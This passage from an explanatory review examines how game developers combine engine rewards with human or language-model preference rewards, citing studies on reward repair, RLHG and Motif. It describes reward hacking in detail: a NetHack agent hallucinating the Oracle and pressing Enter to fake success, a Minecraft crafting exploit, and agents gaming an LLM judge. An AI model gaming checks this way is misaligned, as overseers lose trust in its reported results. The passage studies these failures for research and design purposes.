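Both parts of reward repair contributed to its success. It was less stable and scored lower in all four environments when it used the ordinary loss. The ordinary correction methods were still less data-efficient than reward repair when they used the new loss, except in traffic. Removing only one of the two added terms hurt performance in just two environments. Removing L⁺ did more harm in the pandemic simulation, and removing L⁻ did more harm in glucose control.

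A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a better one, probably because its episodes still contrasted with the exploit. The quality of the original reward mattered more. The method repaired several rewards that undervalued good behaviour, but it did not reach near-optimal play in the gridworld when the starting reward was a random network. Performance also fell when the researchers doubled the label noise setting, which makes a label that was right 90% of the time right only 75% of the time.

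A repaired reward can also fail when agents train on it for longer than they did during the repair. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents for longer, the traffic and pandemic agents did as well or better, but the glucose agent eventually got worse. They recommend using the same amount of training as during the repair. A game studio that keeps training its bots after each update would therefore also need to keep collecting comparisons.

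### Residual Reward Models

The ordinary correction method in these tests came from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which had reported much better results with it on simulated robots. Its experiments started from simple rewards, such as the distance from a robot's hand to an object, from reward code written by GPT-5, or from a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction network took the starting reward as an input and learned from comparisons, using the usual cross-entropy loss.

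Over eight tasks with ten seeds each, this generally beat PEBBLE, which learns from comparisons alone. In two tasks, agents trained only on the starting reward reached at most 60% success, while agents with the correction reached 100%. The starting reward also made training less sensitive to bad labels. The table shows success rates for pressing a button when a program was set to reverse some of the labels.

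| Starting reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

A reversed reward could still be useful. When Cao and colleagues rewarded the agent for moving away from the button, the network learned to invert the signal, and the agent still reached 100% success. On a door-unlocking task, however, the agent learned more slowly with a reversed reward than with none.

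The method probably did well here because following a distance reward takes the robot towards its goal, whereas the exploits in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests led agents away from theirs. Those tests also used a different learning algorithm for both methods, so they don't exactly repeat the original comparison. A developer can watch what the agent does with the engine reward alone. If the agent makes real progress, the ordinary loss may be enough, but if it gets stuck in a loop, comparisons with a reference policy are safer.

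The scale of the engine reward matters too. Cao and colleagues limited the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step, and divided the starting reward by its standard deviation when that was above 1. This scaling would not be enough for a rare, large bonus. If a game awards 100 points on one step in a thousand and nothing otherwise, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the bonus is still worth about 32 after the division, and the correction could lower it by only 1. A developer would have to allow larger corrections or limit the bonus first.

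Cao and colleagues also collected 400 labels from five volunteers for a task in which a robot opens a window. The corrected reward led to faster learning and a higher success rate than PEBBLE. But the labelling screen showed each clip's total true reward as a guide, so the labels were not entirely independent human judgements. The method was also tested on a real robot arm after 800,000 steps of simulated training with synthetic labels. It succeeded in 95% of attempts to pick up a block and move it to a target, while PEBBLE never succeeded. On a simpler pushing task, the method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%.

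### CoRe

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), presented at ICML, also let the hand-written part of the reward improve during training. GPT-4.1 mini wrote candidate reward functions, and the system kept the one that best predicted a set of preference labels. A second network learned a correction from images. The system limited each part to between −0.5 and 0.5 before adding them, so that neither could dominate.

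Choosing reward code by preferences was meant to prevent exploits that a simple success measure misses. In a hammering task, a robot trained with a reward chosen for task completion learned to hit the nail with the hammer's handle, which drove the nail in but was not what the designers wanted.

Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the labels by comparing short videos. It chose the video with more progress 51.5% of the time, chose the wrong one 15.0% of the time, and gave no preference for the rest. When it chose, it was right about 77% of the time. The system also prompted Gemini to identify the frames that mattered most and used its answers to help the network learn which moments to reward.

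| Reward | Average success over seven robot tasks |
|---|---|
| Reward code alone | 83.4% |
| Learned image reward alone | 59.0% |
| CoRe, with both | 99.0% |
| The benchmark's own detailed reward | 99.3% |

CoRe used 500 labels per task. An earlier method that learned only from Gemini's image comparisons used 5,000 and averaged 56.8%. The code was better than the image reward for most rigid objects, but the image reward was better for cloth, rope and water, which are harder to describe in code.

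These results provide little evidence about which styles of behavior people prefer. To help Gemini judge the images, Ni and colleagues made the robot arm transparent, which left the objects visible but hid how the arm moved. They averaged only three runs per task and measured success or task scores, not whether people liked the result. For a companion bot, the equivalent would be judging a rescue by the teammate's health without seeing how the bot behaved.

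### Staying uncertain about the goal

A corrected reward is still one fixed guess about what people want. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead proposed treating the written reward as evidence about the goal. They assume that a designer chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in the situations used for testing, so it may be unreliable about anything those situations did not contain.

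Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of measured features, such as hits and time spent. The method estimates how likely it is that a set of weights w is the true one:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

φ contains the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and β sets how reliable the designer is assumed to be. Z(w) prevents the formula from favouring weights that give every behaviour a high score. Two sets of weights fit the evidence equally well if they differ only in how they score features absent from the test environment.

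Suppose the companion bot's developer tests its reward only on maps without civilians, and a new map includes them. The true weight on hitting a civilian could be −2, 0 or +2, and the tests can't distinguish these. A shot would hit one enemy and one civilian, so its true value is −1, 1 or 3. The average is 1, so a bot that maximises the average will shoot. A bot that plans for the worst case will assume the value is −1 and not shoot.

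Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a gridworld where the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. An agent that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the cautious agent reliably avoided it in the simpler versions. The cautious agent did less well when it relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. Its caution would also keep it away from good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method would be hard to apply to a large modern game because it must solve planning problems while estimating the reward weights, and it assumes that a weighted sum can express the true goal.

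It also assumes that the written reward worked during testing, so it suits a reward that succeeds on old maps and may fail on new ones. The assumption did not hold in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' environments, where the original reward already failed during training.

Human judgements can reduce uncertainty about the reward, but they don't always remove it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of information together narrow the possible rewards further than either does alone if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Many kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities in a single environment, so data from several environments may help more. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method that infers a common goal from rewards that designers write separately for each environment.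 A game developer could do the same with different maps.

The sources may also contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She might say this only to impress her friends, or she might really want to eat better but keep giving in to temptation. At least one interpretation must be wrong, but the evidence doesn't show which.

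Multiplying probabilities, the standard way to combine evidence, can make a compromise look almost impossible when the engine reward and human preferences conflict, even though the compromise could be what the developer wants. Suppose the engine reward implies a 98% chance that the companion bot should put hits first, a 1% chance that it should put teamwork first and a 1% chance that it should balance them. Raters' choices imply 98% for teamwork and 1% for each of the others. Multiplying and rescaling gives 49.7% for hits, 49.7% for teamwork and only 0.5% for balance.

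Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the combined estimate should allow for either source being right about each feature, and for trade-offs between the two. It should give similar weight to the behaviour each reward produces. But where both rewards produce the same behaviour, the estimate should mostly preserve it, or the agent will be too uncertain to do anything useful. These aims conflict, since an agent that always trusts what the sources agree on can't recover when both are wrong.

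Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for rewards that explain behaviour between the two extremes instead of averaging the weights, because intermediate weights may still produce only extreme behaviour, as with the companion bot's three styles of play. In a toy environment, the method balanced caution and usefulness well. An agent that keeps track of several possible goals this way could act where they agree and ask a person before doing something that would make one of them unachievable. A game bot can't stop a match to ask, but its developer could collect the situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions and show them to raters before the next round of training.

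## Rewarding an agent for a human teammate's success

A developer can reward an agent for helping a human teammate reach their goals if players can name those goals and the engine can measure them. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using Honor of Kings, a Tencent game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. They started from Wukong, an agent that had learned to win alongside other agents and was as good as the top 1% of players. One person who played with it wrote that such teammates "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued".

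### From a survey to an engine reward

The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted to achieve in a match. Each could vote for up to five goals from a list of eight, or add others. A high MVP (most valuable player) score received the most votes, ahead of winning. Taking part in team fights, highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources came next.

The researchers then wrote a reward for those four personal goals, using events that the engine records about the human player:

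| Goal | What counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MVP score | Kills and assists | +1 each |
| | Deaths | −1 each |
| | Damage to enemy heroes | 0.3 |
| | Health | 3 |
| Participation | Share of players taking part in a team fight | 1 |
| Highlights | Double, triple, quadruple or quintuple kill | 2 |
| Resources | Collecting a power-up or a healing item | 1 each |

Players' views affected training only through the choice of goals. The researchers set the weights, nobody compared clips of play, and there was no reward model.

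### Credit for what the human would have done anyway

The simplest way to use this reward is to add it to the agent's own:

G + αG_H

G is the agent's return from its original reward, G_H is the human's return from the four goals, and α is a weight that Gao and colleagues set to 2. The original reward also gave 1 point for a kill, so a kill by the human was worth twice as much to the agent as its own kill, not counting the gold and experience that kills bring.

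The researchers trained one version of Wukong this way and tested it with a simulated human, a network that had learned to imitate skilled players. Over 10,000 matches, the simulated human did better on all four goals than it did with the original Wukong. But the new version followed it around for the entire match, and the team won so much less often that the researchers left this version out of their tests with people.

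Gao and colleagues blame the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out whose actions earned a reward. A good player gets kills without help, but an agent that happens to be standing nearby receives part of the credit, and training then makes it more likely to stand nearby.

### Subtracting the human's expected return

Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), tries to reward the agent only for what it adds:

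1. Pair the original agent with the simulated human, and train a network to predict the human's return from each situation. Freeze this prediction, V₀.
2. Train a new copy of the agent with the same simulated human. Subtract V₀ from the human's actual return to get the *gain*, Δ = G_H − V₀.
3. Train a second network to predict the average gain in each situation, using only the cases where the gain was positive. Call this average Δ₊.
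4. Update the policy with A + α(Δ − Δ₊), where A is the agent's ordinary advantage on its original reward.

Half of the training matches had only agents on the team, because training entirely with the simulated human weakened the agent's ability to win.

Suppose the companion bot's human teammate would earn 6 points from the current position with the original bot. The new bot tries four actions equally often:

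| What the bot does | Human's return | Gain over 6 | RLHG: gain minus 3 | Plain version: return minus 6.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the human's attack | 10 | +4 | +1 | +3.25 |
| Distracts an enemy | 8 | +2 | −1 | +1.25 |
| Follows without helping | 6 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Takes the human's kill | 3 | −3 | −6 | −3.75 |

The positive gains are 4 and 2, so Δ₊ is 3. If covering the attack has an advantage of −0.5 on the bot's original reward, its total is −0.5 + (2 × 1) = +1.5, and training makes it more likely. Distracting an enemy gets a negative value even though it helped, because it helped less than the average helpful action. The method uses only the positive gains to compute the average it subtracts, but the policy learns from all four actions.

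### Why the subtraction helped

The plain version also subtracted a baseline, the human's expected return with the current agent, which is 6.75 in this example. The last two columns of the table therefore differ by 2.25 in every row. This constant difference does not change the average update, because the four action probabilities must add up to one and cannot all rise or fall together. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a related method, in which a baseline's expected contribution to the policy update is zero.

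If following the human earns enough extra points to make up for lost matches, RLHG should reinforce it too, because the subtraction doesn't change what the agent is ultimately rewarded for.

It could still make a difference in practice, because each update uses a limited number of matches. Suppose the bot follows the human without helping, and the human gets lucky and earns 8 points instead of 6. The plain version gives following a value of +1.25 and reinforces it, while RLHG gives it 8 − 6 − 3 = −1 and doesn't reinforce it. Wukong's learning algorithm also limits how far each batch can change the policy, with different limits for positive and negative advantages, so shifting all the values can affect training.

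The choice of α may also explain part of the result. Gao and colleagues picked α = 2 after trying several values with RLHG, then used the same value for the plain version. A lower weight might have stopped the plain version from following the human so closely. Lowering α is worth trying first, since it takes much less work than training two more networks.

A model may predict the human's return accurately but still misjudge how much one action contributed to it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this in a simulator where eight agents fight a fire. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events but without one agent's intervention. Rewarding each agent for the difference its intervention made led to a burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, of 20.9%, compared with 26.6%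 under a shared team reward. Rewards based on a trained network's credit estimates did no better than the shared reward. Four such networks predicted the team's return well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

A studio that controls its engine could run similar replays with a simulated human. If it rewarded the bot for each difference, though, the bot might learn to let the human fall into greater danger before rescuing them, because the rescue would then make more difference.

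### What happened with real players

Gao and colleagues then had 30 people play 20 matches each. Half of the people ranked in the top 1% of players and half in the top 30%. Each person played with four copies of Wukong or four copies of the RLHG agent, without knowing which. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the simulated human. After each match, the participants rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

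| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: RLHG | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |
| Rating: reasonable behaviour | 2.81 | 4.06 | 2.03 | 3.60 |
| Rating: help with personal goals | 2.94 | 4.14 | 2.10 | 3.50 |
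| Rating: gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Rating: overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

Players in the top 30% did better on all four personal goals with the RLHG agent than players in the top 1% did with Wukong. On the last two rating scales, where 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates, Wukong scored 3 or lower, while the RLHG agent scored well above 3 in both groups.

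The effect on the win rate is uncertain. The win rates are consistent with 150 matches with each agent in each group, which would mean a drop from 78 wins to 70 for the stronger players and from 51 to 45 for the others. Differences that small could easily be chance, but the win rate also fell slightly in the simulated matches, so the drop is probably real.

Losing more often may even have lowered the RLHG agent's ratings. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), players who won gave their AI teammate an average trust score of 3.36, compared with 2.44 from those who lost or drew, although there were only 21 games. Gao and colleagues also gave their participants a financial reason to care about winning, paying them $5 per match and another $2 for a win.

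The instructions probably favored the helpful agent. The researchers told participants beforehand that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, which may have led people to judge the agents by that standard. The sample was also small. All 30 participants had played for more than three years, and the same people had voted on the goals. Players who care about other things might have been less impressed. The ratings show that people preferred a helpful agent to Wukong, but not that the subtraction was necessary, because nobody played with the plain weighted version.

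### Switching between helping and winning

To limit the losses, Gao and colleagues added a switch between helping the human and playing to win, which can change during a match. The switch is an extra input to the policy network, set to 1 for helping and 0 for winning. Wukong's original value network estimates, on a normalised scale, how well the match is going for the team. The agent helps the human when this estimate is above a threshold and plays to win otherwise.

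With a threshold of 0.6, the agent would let the human take a valuable monster at an estimate of 0.7 but might take it itself at 0.5. The agent always helps at a threshold of 0 and never helps at 1. In tests with the simulated human, higher thresholds led to more wins but less success on the personal goals. The switch responds to the current match, unlike an engine floor, which affects the trained policy's average performance. A developer can also change the threshold without retraining.

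The switch makes the agent stop helping when the team is losing, which may be when a player most wants help. Weaker players would also get less help, because their teams are behind more often. If the estimate hovers around the threshold, the agent could keep changing its behaviour in ways that look arbitrary to the human. To reduce this switching, a developer could use two thresholds, so that the agent starts helping above 0.65, for example, and stops only below 0.55.

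### Are highlights and MVP scores what players value?

The survey is some evidence that they are, but all eight goals it listed were things an engine can count, such as kills, deaths and resources. Players could add their own goals, but people tend to choose from the options they are given. A different goal might have come first if the list had included "my teammates notice what I'm trying to do".

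The ratings don't settle the question either, because the RLHG agent raised players' scores but also stayed close to them and left monsters for them. Players may have liked this courtesy more than the higher scores, as they seemed to in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game. A developer could separate these explanations by comparing an agent that raises the player's MVP score from a distance with one that stays close and cooperates but leaves the score unchanged.

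A high MVP score might also lose its appeal once players realise that their teammates are handing them kills. Each person played only about ten matches with the RLHG agent, too few to tell whether the enthusiasm would last.

Helping one player can also harm another, such as when two people want the same monster and the agent gives it to one of them. Gao and colleagues tested teams with a single human and left teams with several to future work. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in simulated gridworlds, where an assistant learned to increase one person's influence over what happens next. Compared with a reference assistant, it reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the gridworlds, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

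The assistant in those tests had no list of human goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) recommends this approach because a developer only has to widen the range of outcomes the person can bring about, without guessing which ones the person wants. It would avoid the problem of a badly chosen survey list, but it wouldn't protect the other players, as Yang and colleagues' results show.

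### Newer game teammates

*CollabBench* (2026), by researchers in Shanghai and at Tencent, rewards a language-model agent for how it treats its partner rather than for what the partner achieves. The agent plays a household game and a cooking game with simulated players who have different personalities. It receives a task score for the whole match and a separate reward at each step. The step reward is for giving a valid response, choosing to send a message, and being helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, as judged by another language model.

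The second reward is based on a judge's scores for the agent's own words and actions, so the agent gets no credit for a partner's independent success. But the agent can now try to game the judge's scores, for instance by chatting constantly to collect the message reward. The researchers rely on the judge to score empty messages low. Even after training, the agent's communication and empathy remained imperfect, and the researchers consider reward hacking an open problem.

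Fifteen people tried the agent before training, after training on the task score alone, and after training on both rewards. Both trained versions finished the household tasks in significantly fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants described the version trained on the task score alone as efficient but cold, and rated the version trained on both rewards much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy. In simulated matches, agents trained on the task score alone had gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone.

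Players can also state their goals during the match. *F.A.C.U.L* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion for Tencent's shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite that follows spoken orders such as "clear the second floor". The companion interpreted 87.2% of commands correctly and responded in about 0.6 seconds. In a study of 24 regular players, the companion and random human teammates were the favourites for overall enjoyment, ahead of playing alone or using a menu of fixed commands. All 24 had used the companion before, so the study may have missed people who tried it and gave up.

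This companion carries out orders with hand-written behaviours instead of learning from a reward. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a player's orders to choose which goals an RLHG agent supports in that match. A player who keeps asking for cover probably wants something different from one who asks the bot to stay out of the way, even if both would have voted for a high MVP score.

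## Failures that appear only when the rewards are combined

An agent trained on both the engine reward and the preference reward can cheat even when a developer sees no cheating from agents trained on each reward alone. This happens when one reward teaches the agent a skill that lets it exploit the other. It differs from one reward outweighing the other, and from an agent following a teammate around because it gets credit for the teammate's kills.

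The clearest example comes from NetHack, a game in which the player explores a monster-filled dungeon with a new layout each game. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents on engine rewards alone, on a preference reward alone, and on both together. The preferences came from Llama 2, a language model, not people, so the study tests a substitute for human judgement.

### How Motif turned messages into a reward

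NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "You find a hidden door." Motif used these messages in three stages:

1. The researchers collected messages from agents at different points in their training and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, Llama 2 chose the message that suggested more progress, or neither.
2. A reward model learned to predict those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. It saw only the message, not the rest of the screen.
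3. A new agent trained on the reward model's scores, either alone or added to an engine reward.

In one comparison, Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone."

Before training the agent, the researchers normalised each message's score s and converted it into a reward:

r_P = s / N³ if s is at or above the median, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. A message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. Even endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. The threshold at the median removes some of the noise in Llama 2's choices, but it also removes penalties, so kicking a pet kitten earns 0, the same as an uninteresting message.

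The division by N³ was essential because, without it, agents got stuck trying to use armour and weapons that their controls didn't support. Llama 2 tends to prefer steps that often lead to progress, such as opening a door. This preference risks the error that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses.

Agents trained on the preference reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents rushed down into the dungeon for quick points and met monsters they were too weak to fight. The agents with only the preference reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. Agents with both rewards used those fighting skills to go deeper.

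The combination worked best when the two rewards had about equal weights. As Klissarov and colleagues raised the weight on the score, the agents' scores tended to fall, eventually to the level of agents trained on the score alone.

### The hallucinated oracle

Another NetHack task pays 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations. The agent trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, but when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different routine:

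1. Survive for thousands of turns until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill the mold and eat it, which causes hallucinations that make every monster look like a random other one.
3. Stand next to a monster without attacking it until it looks like the Oracle.

D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and Misalignment by Composition on NetHack* why reaching a hallucinated Oracle counted as success. The engine checks for the Oracle's symbol in a square next to the agent, and a hallucinated Oracle has the same symbol as the real one.

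In the comments on that post, a reader objected that the trick should rarely work. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so if the appearance changes at random once per turn, the agent would need about 137 turns beside a monster to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle. A beginner's character would probably die first. One of Motif's lead authors then found that the agent was pressing Enter, which changes the hallucination without advancing the game's clock. The monster couldn't attack, so the agent could keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appeared.

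Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*: two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce misaligned behaviour together.

### Why neither reward alone produced the exploit

An agent trained on the Oracle reward alone never reached the Oracle, real or hallucinated, so it never received a reward to learn from. An agent trained on the preference reward alone learned to survive and fight, but received no reward for reaching a monster that looked like the Oracle.

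The following table uses illustrative numbers. Suppose the preference reward adds up to 10 points per game, and the engine adds 50 points whenever its check succeeds. An agent that can survive passes the check 5% of the time if it looks for the real Oracle and 30% of the time if it hallucinates. An untrained agent dies before it can do either.

| What the agent does | Engine reward alone, untrained agent | Preference reward alone | Both, once the agent can survive | Both, with a corrected check |
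|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays carefully near the start | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Looks for the real Oracle | 0 | 8 | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Hallucinates the Oracle | 0 | 6 | 6 + 15 = 21 | 6 |

The engine reward alone gives the untrained agent no reason to prefer any of the three, and the preference reward alone favours careful play. Once the agent can survive, adding the engine reward makes hallucinating the best choice by far. The real weights favoured success even more strongly, because the researchers multiplied the Oracle reward by 10 and the preference reward by 0.1. One success was therefore worth as much as 5,000 new messages with a score of 1, before discounting.

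The engine's check was wrong from the start, but the agent trained on it alone was too weak to find the error. The name "misalignment by composition" can wrongly suggest that both rewards were sound until they were combined. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the success rate as 40% and reports a similar explanation, that the preference reward made the agent's search more powerful and exposed it to rarer parts of the game. A better explorer might have found the same exploit with the engine reward alone, so a developer can't conclude that an engine reward is safe because a weak agent failed to exploit it.

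A small change to Llama 2's instructions also removed the exploit. The new instructions asked for essentially the same judgement, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained on the Oracle reward and the resulting preference reward went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle, possibly because the new preference reward taught it to descend more safely. In the table, an agent that reached the real Oracle half the time would earn 8 + 25 = 33 points, more than it could earn by hallucinating.

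The rewording did not reliably fix the problem, because the engine's check still accepted a hallucinated Oracle. Its effect would also have been hard to predict, since the two sets of instructions led to similar results on the ordinary score task. A developer who compared them only on that task would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the check so that it counted a success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still found the Oracle, though less often than under the faulty check. They had therefore learned skills from the preference reward that were useful for both the intended task and the exploit.

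Adjusting the mix of rewards automatically probably wouldn't have prevented the exploit. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) warns that simply adding an auxiliary reward can produce behaviour that conflicts with the main reward, and proposes learning how to combine them. But it uses the main reward as the standard for evaluating the combination. In the Oracle task, the main reward contained the error, so such a method could favour whichever combination produced the most hallucinated successes.

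### Later work on NetHack and a similar case in Minecraft

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), Zheng, Henaff and colleagues reran Motif's code with Llama 3.1. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions did about equally well on the score and Oracle tasks, whereas a larger Llama 2 had helped in the original study. Their own system, ONI, collects a language model's judgements while the agent trains. Its best version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle task, where it still performed well. Agents trained on the engine reward alone again failed completely at the Oracle task.

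These results support the finding that the combined reward succeeds where the engine reward alone fails. They don't show how often the new agents hallucinated, because Zheng and colleagues knowingly kept the original task, which counts real and false successes equally.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a successor to Motif, avoids adding the rewards together. It trained five skills, such as descending stairs and trading with shopkeepers. Each skill had no engine reward, only its own preference reward based on Llama 3.1's choices. A language model then wrote code that decides which skill to use at each moment. Since no skill trains on the engine's check for success, training can't reinforce a false success of the kind in the Oracle task. A skill could still exploit errors in its own reward model, though, and the code could combine the skills badly.

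Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in Minecraft. OpenAI trained an agent to imitate human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click an item in the recipe book and close its inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The agent received the engine's reward but couldn't use the item to make anything else.

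A version that had specialised in the first few minutes of human play did not learn this trick. The researchers suspected that it already knew the basic crafting steps well enough to follow the intended route. As with the reworded instructions in NetHack, the skills an agent had before training on the engine reward seem to have affected whether it found the intended solution or the exploit. However, the human data in Minecraft came from demonstrations rather than preferences, so this case is only analogous to a hybrid reward.

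### Play that the reward model has never seen

An engine reward can also lead an agent into situations that raters never judged. Suppose raters have only seen the companion bot fight at close range, and the reward model has learned that aiming at the same enemy as a teammate is good teamwork. The bot then learns from the engine reward to shoot from a distant roof. The reward model may rate shooting from the roof highly even though the teammate is fighting alone. With the preference reward alone, the bot might never have climbed onto the roof.

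Frozen reward models in Atari failed even without an engine reward. The claim that an engine reward makes such failures more likely is an inference, and Motif provides some evidence that they don't always happen. The researchers froze Motif's reward model before training the new agents, some of which scored twice as high as the agents that had supplied the messages. The reward model kept working when the researchers removed every pair containing a message from a game that scored above 700. Performance collapsed only when they cut the data to a few tens of thousands of pairs.

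Messages may make this kind of transfer easier. "You kill the newt!" means much the same thing in a beginner's game as in an expert's, but an unfamiliar camera angle could confuse a reward model that uses images.

Collecting judgements during training, as ONI does, should reduce the problem, but the choice of examples matters. In ONI, the language model could usually judge no more than 0.04% of what the agent observed. When Zheng and colleagues kept only one copy of each message, the version of ONI trained on comparisons failed to learn. They suspect that it saw too few comparisons involving common messages, including the blank one. A developer who looks for unfamiliar play to label should therefore also include enough ordinary play.

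A developer could test the inference directly by training two agents with the same frozen reward model, adding the engine reward for only one of them, and having raters compare clips from each agent. If the reward model predicts the raters' choices much less accurately for the agent with the engine reward, that reward has probably led the agent to behave in ways the model's training data didn't cover.

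### Counting the score twice

If raters can see the score, their judgements may include part of the engine reward. Suppose each extra point raises a rater's teamwork score by c, and T is the score the rater would have given without seeing the points. The weighted sum then becomes

r_E + w(T + c × r_E) = (1 + wc) × r_E + wT

The engine reward now has a weight of 1 + wc instead of 1. In the earlier example, the companion bot lost one engine point by shielding but raised its teamwork score by 1.3, so shielding was better only if w, the weight on the preference reward, was above 0.77. If c is 0.3, the 1.3 gain shrinks to 1.0, and w must be above 1. If c is 1.3, the gain disappears, and no value of w makes shielding better.

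*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence that a visible score influences raters. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery van on a grid. The van lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One group of 39 people saw the total reward for each path, while a control group of 42 did not. Nobody told the first group to use the totals, but their choices followed the totals significantly more closely than the control group's did.

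Both groups had learned how the rewards worked, and the goal of the task was to maximise them. The researchers wanted the choices to match the totals because that makes the reward easier to learn. In a hybrid reward, the judgements should instead add what the engine misses. The same influence could cause double counting in a game agent, but this is an inference, since the study didn't train an agent on both signals.

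A visible score could even push raters to judge by a standard they don't fully accept. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to prefer the path with the higher score so far, and another ten to prefer the path with the higher possible final score. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 on average, and the second group at 6.3. People seem to care about where a path leads, which a running score doesn't show.

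Motif had a similar overlap because Llama 2's standard instructions were to prefer agents that maximise the score. Adding the preference reward to the score therefore rewarded some achievements twice. This helped because a high score was the goal, and agents trained on the preference reward alone scored lower when the researchers removed that instruction. The overlap would be harmful if the developer wanted the preference reward to restrain the pursuit of points. Hiding the on-screen score from raters does not prevent the overlap if they are still instructed to reward a high score.

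Training a correction g to the engine reward, as described earlier, avoids counting the score twice, because the total r_E + g has to match the raters' choices. But if seeing the score biased those choices, the correction will learn the bias.

### When a game update leaves one reward behind

An engine reward usually changes as soon as the game's code changes, while a reward model still reflects preferences about the old version. Suppose an update lets wounded players heal themselves in two seconds. Players may now want the companion bot to keep attacking, but the old reward model still rewards the bot for shielding them.

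The engine reward can also stop fitting the game, as in the earlier example of an update that doubles the points for a hit. *Reinforcement Learning for the Game of Balatro* (2026) notes that updates to this card game changed its core scoring rules and the rarity of its Joker cards. Strategies learned in simulators of older versions then did not carry over to the current game.

A reward model may have learned the wrong rule long before an update reveals it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined a learned reward that closely matched the true one in the gridworld where it was trained. The learned reward seemed to depend only on the state after each move, although the true reward followed a different rule, and its outputs changed significantly in a modified gridworld. An agent may still behave well by luck, but the paper also describes a possible change that would make it fail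 completely, because the learned reward would lead it to an object that destroys its goal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that some kinds of feedback leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained when the game's rules change in enough states. Suppose a barrel explodes half the time when the companion bot shoots it, and the feedback shows only that shooting it is worth 1 point on average. A reward model could give 1 point for either outcome, or 2 points for an explosion and 0 for a dud. If an update raises the chance of an explosion to 90%, shooting is worth 1 point under the first model and 1.8 under the second. The old feedback fits both models, so it can't show which is right. Asking raters to compare clips of an explosion and a dud would provide the missing information, so clips are safer here than judgements of the bot's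 decisions alone.

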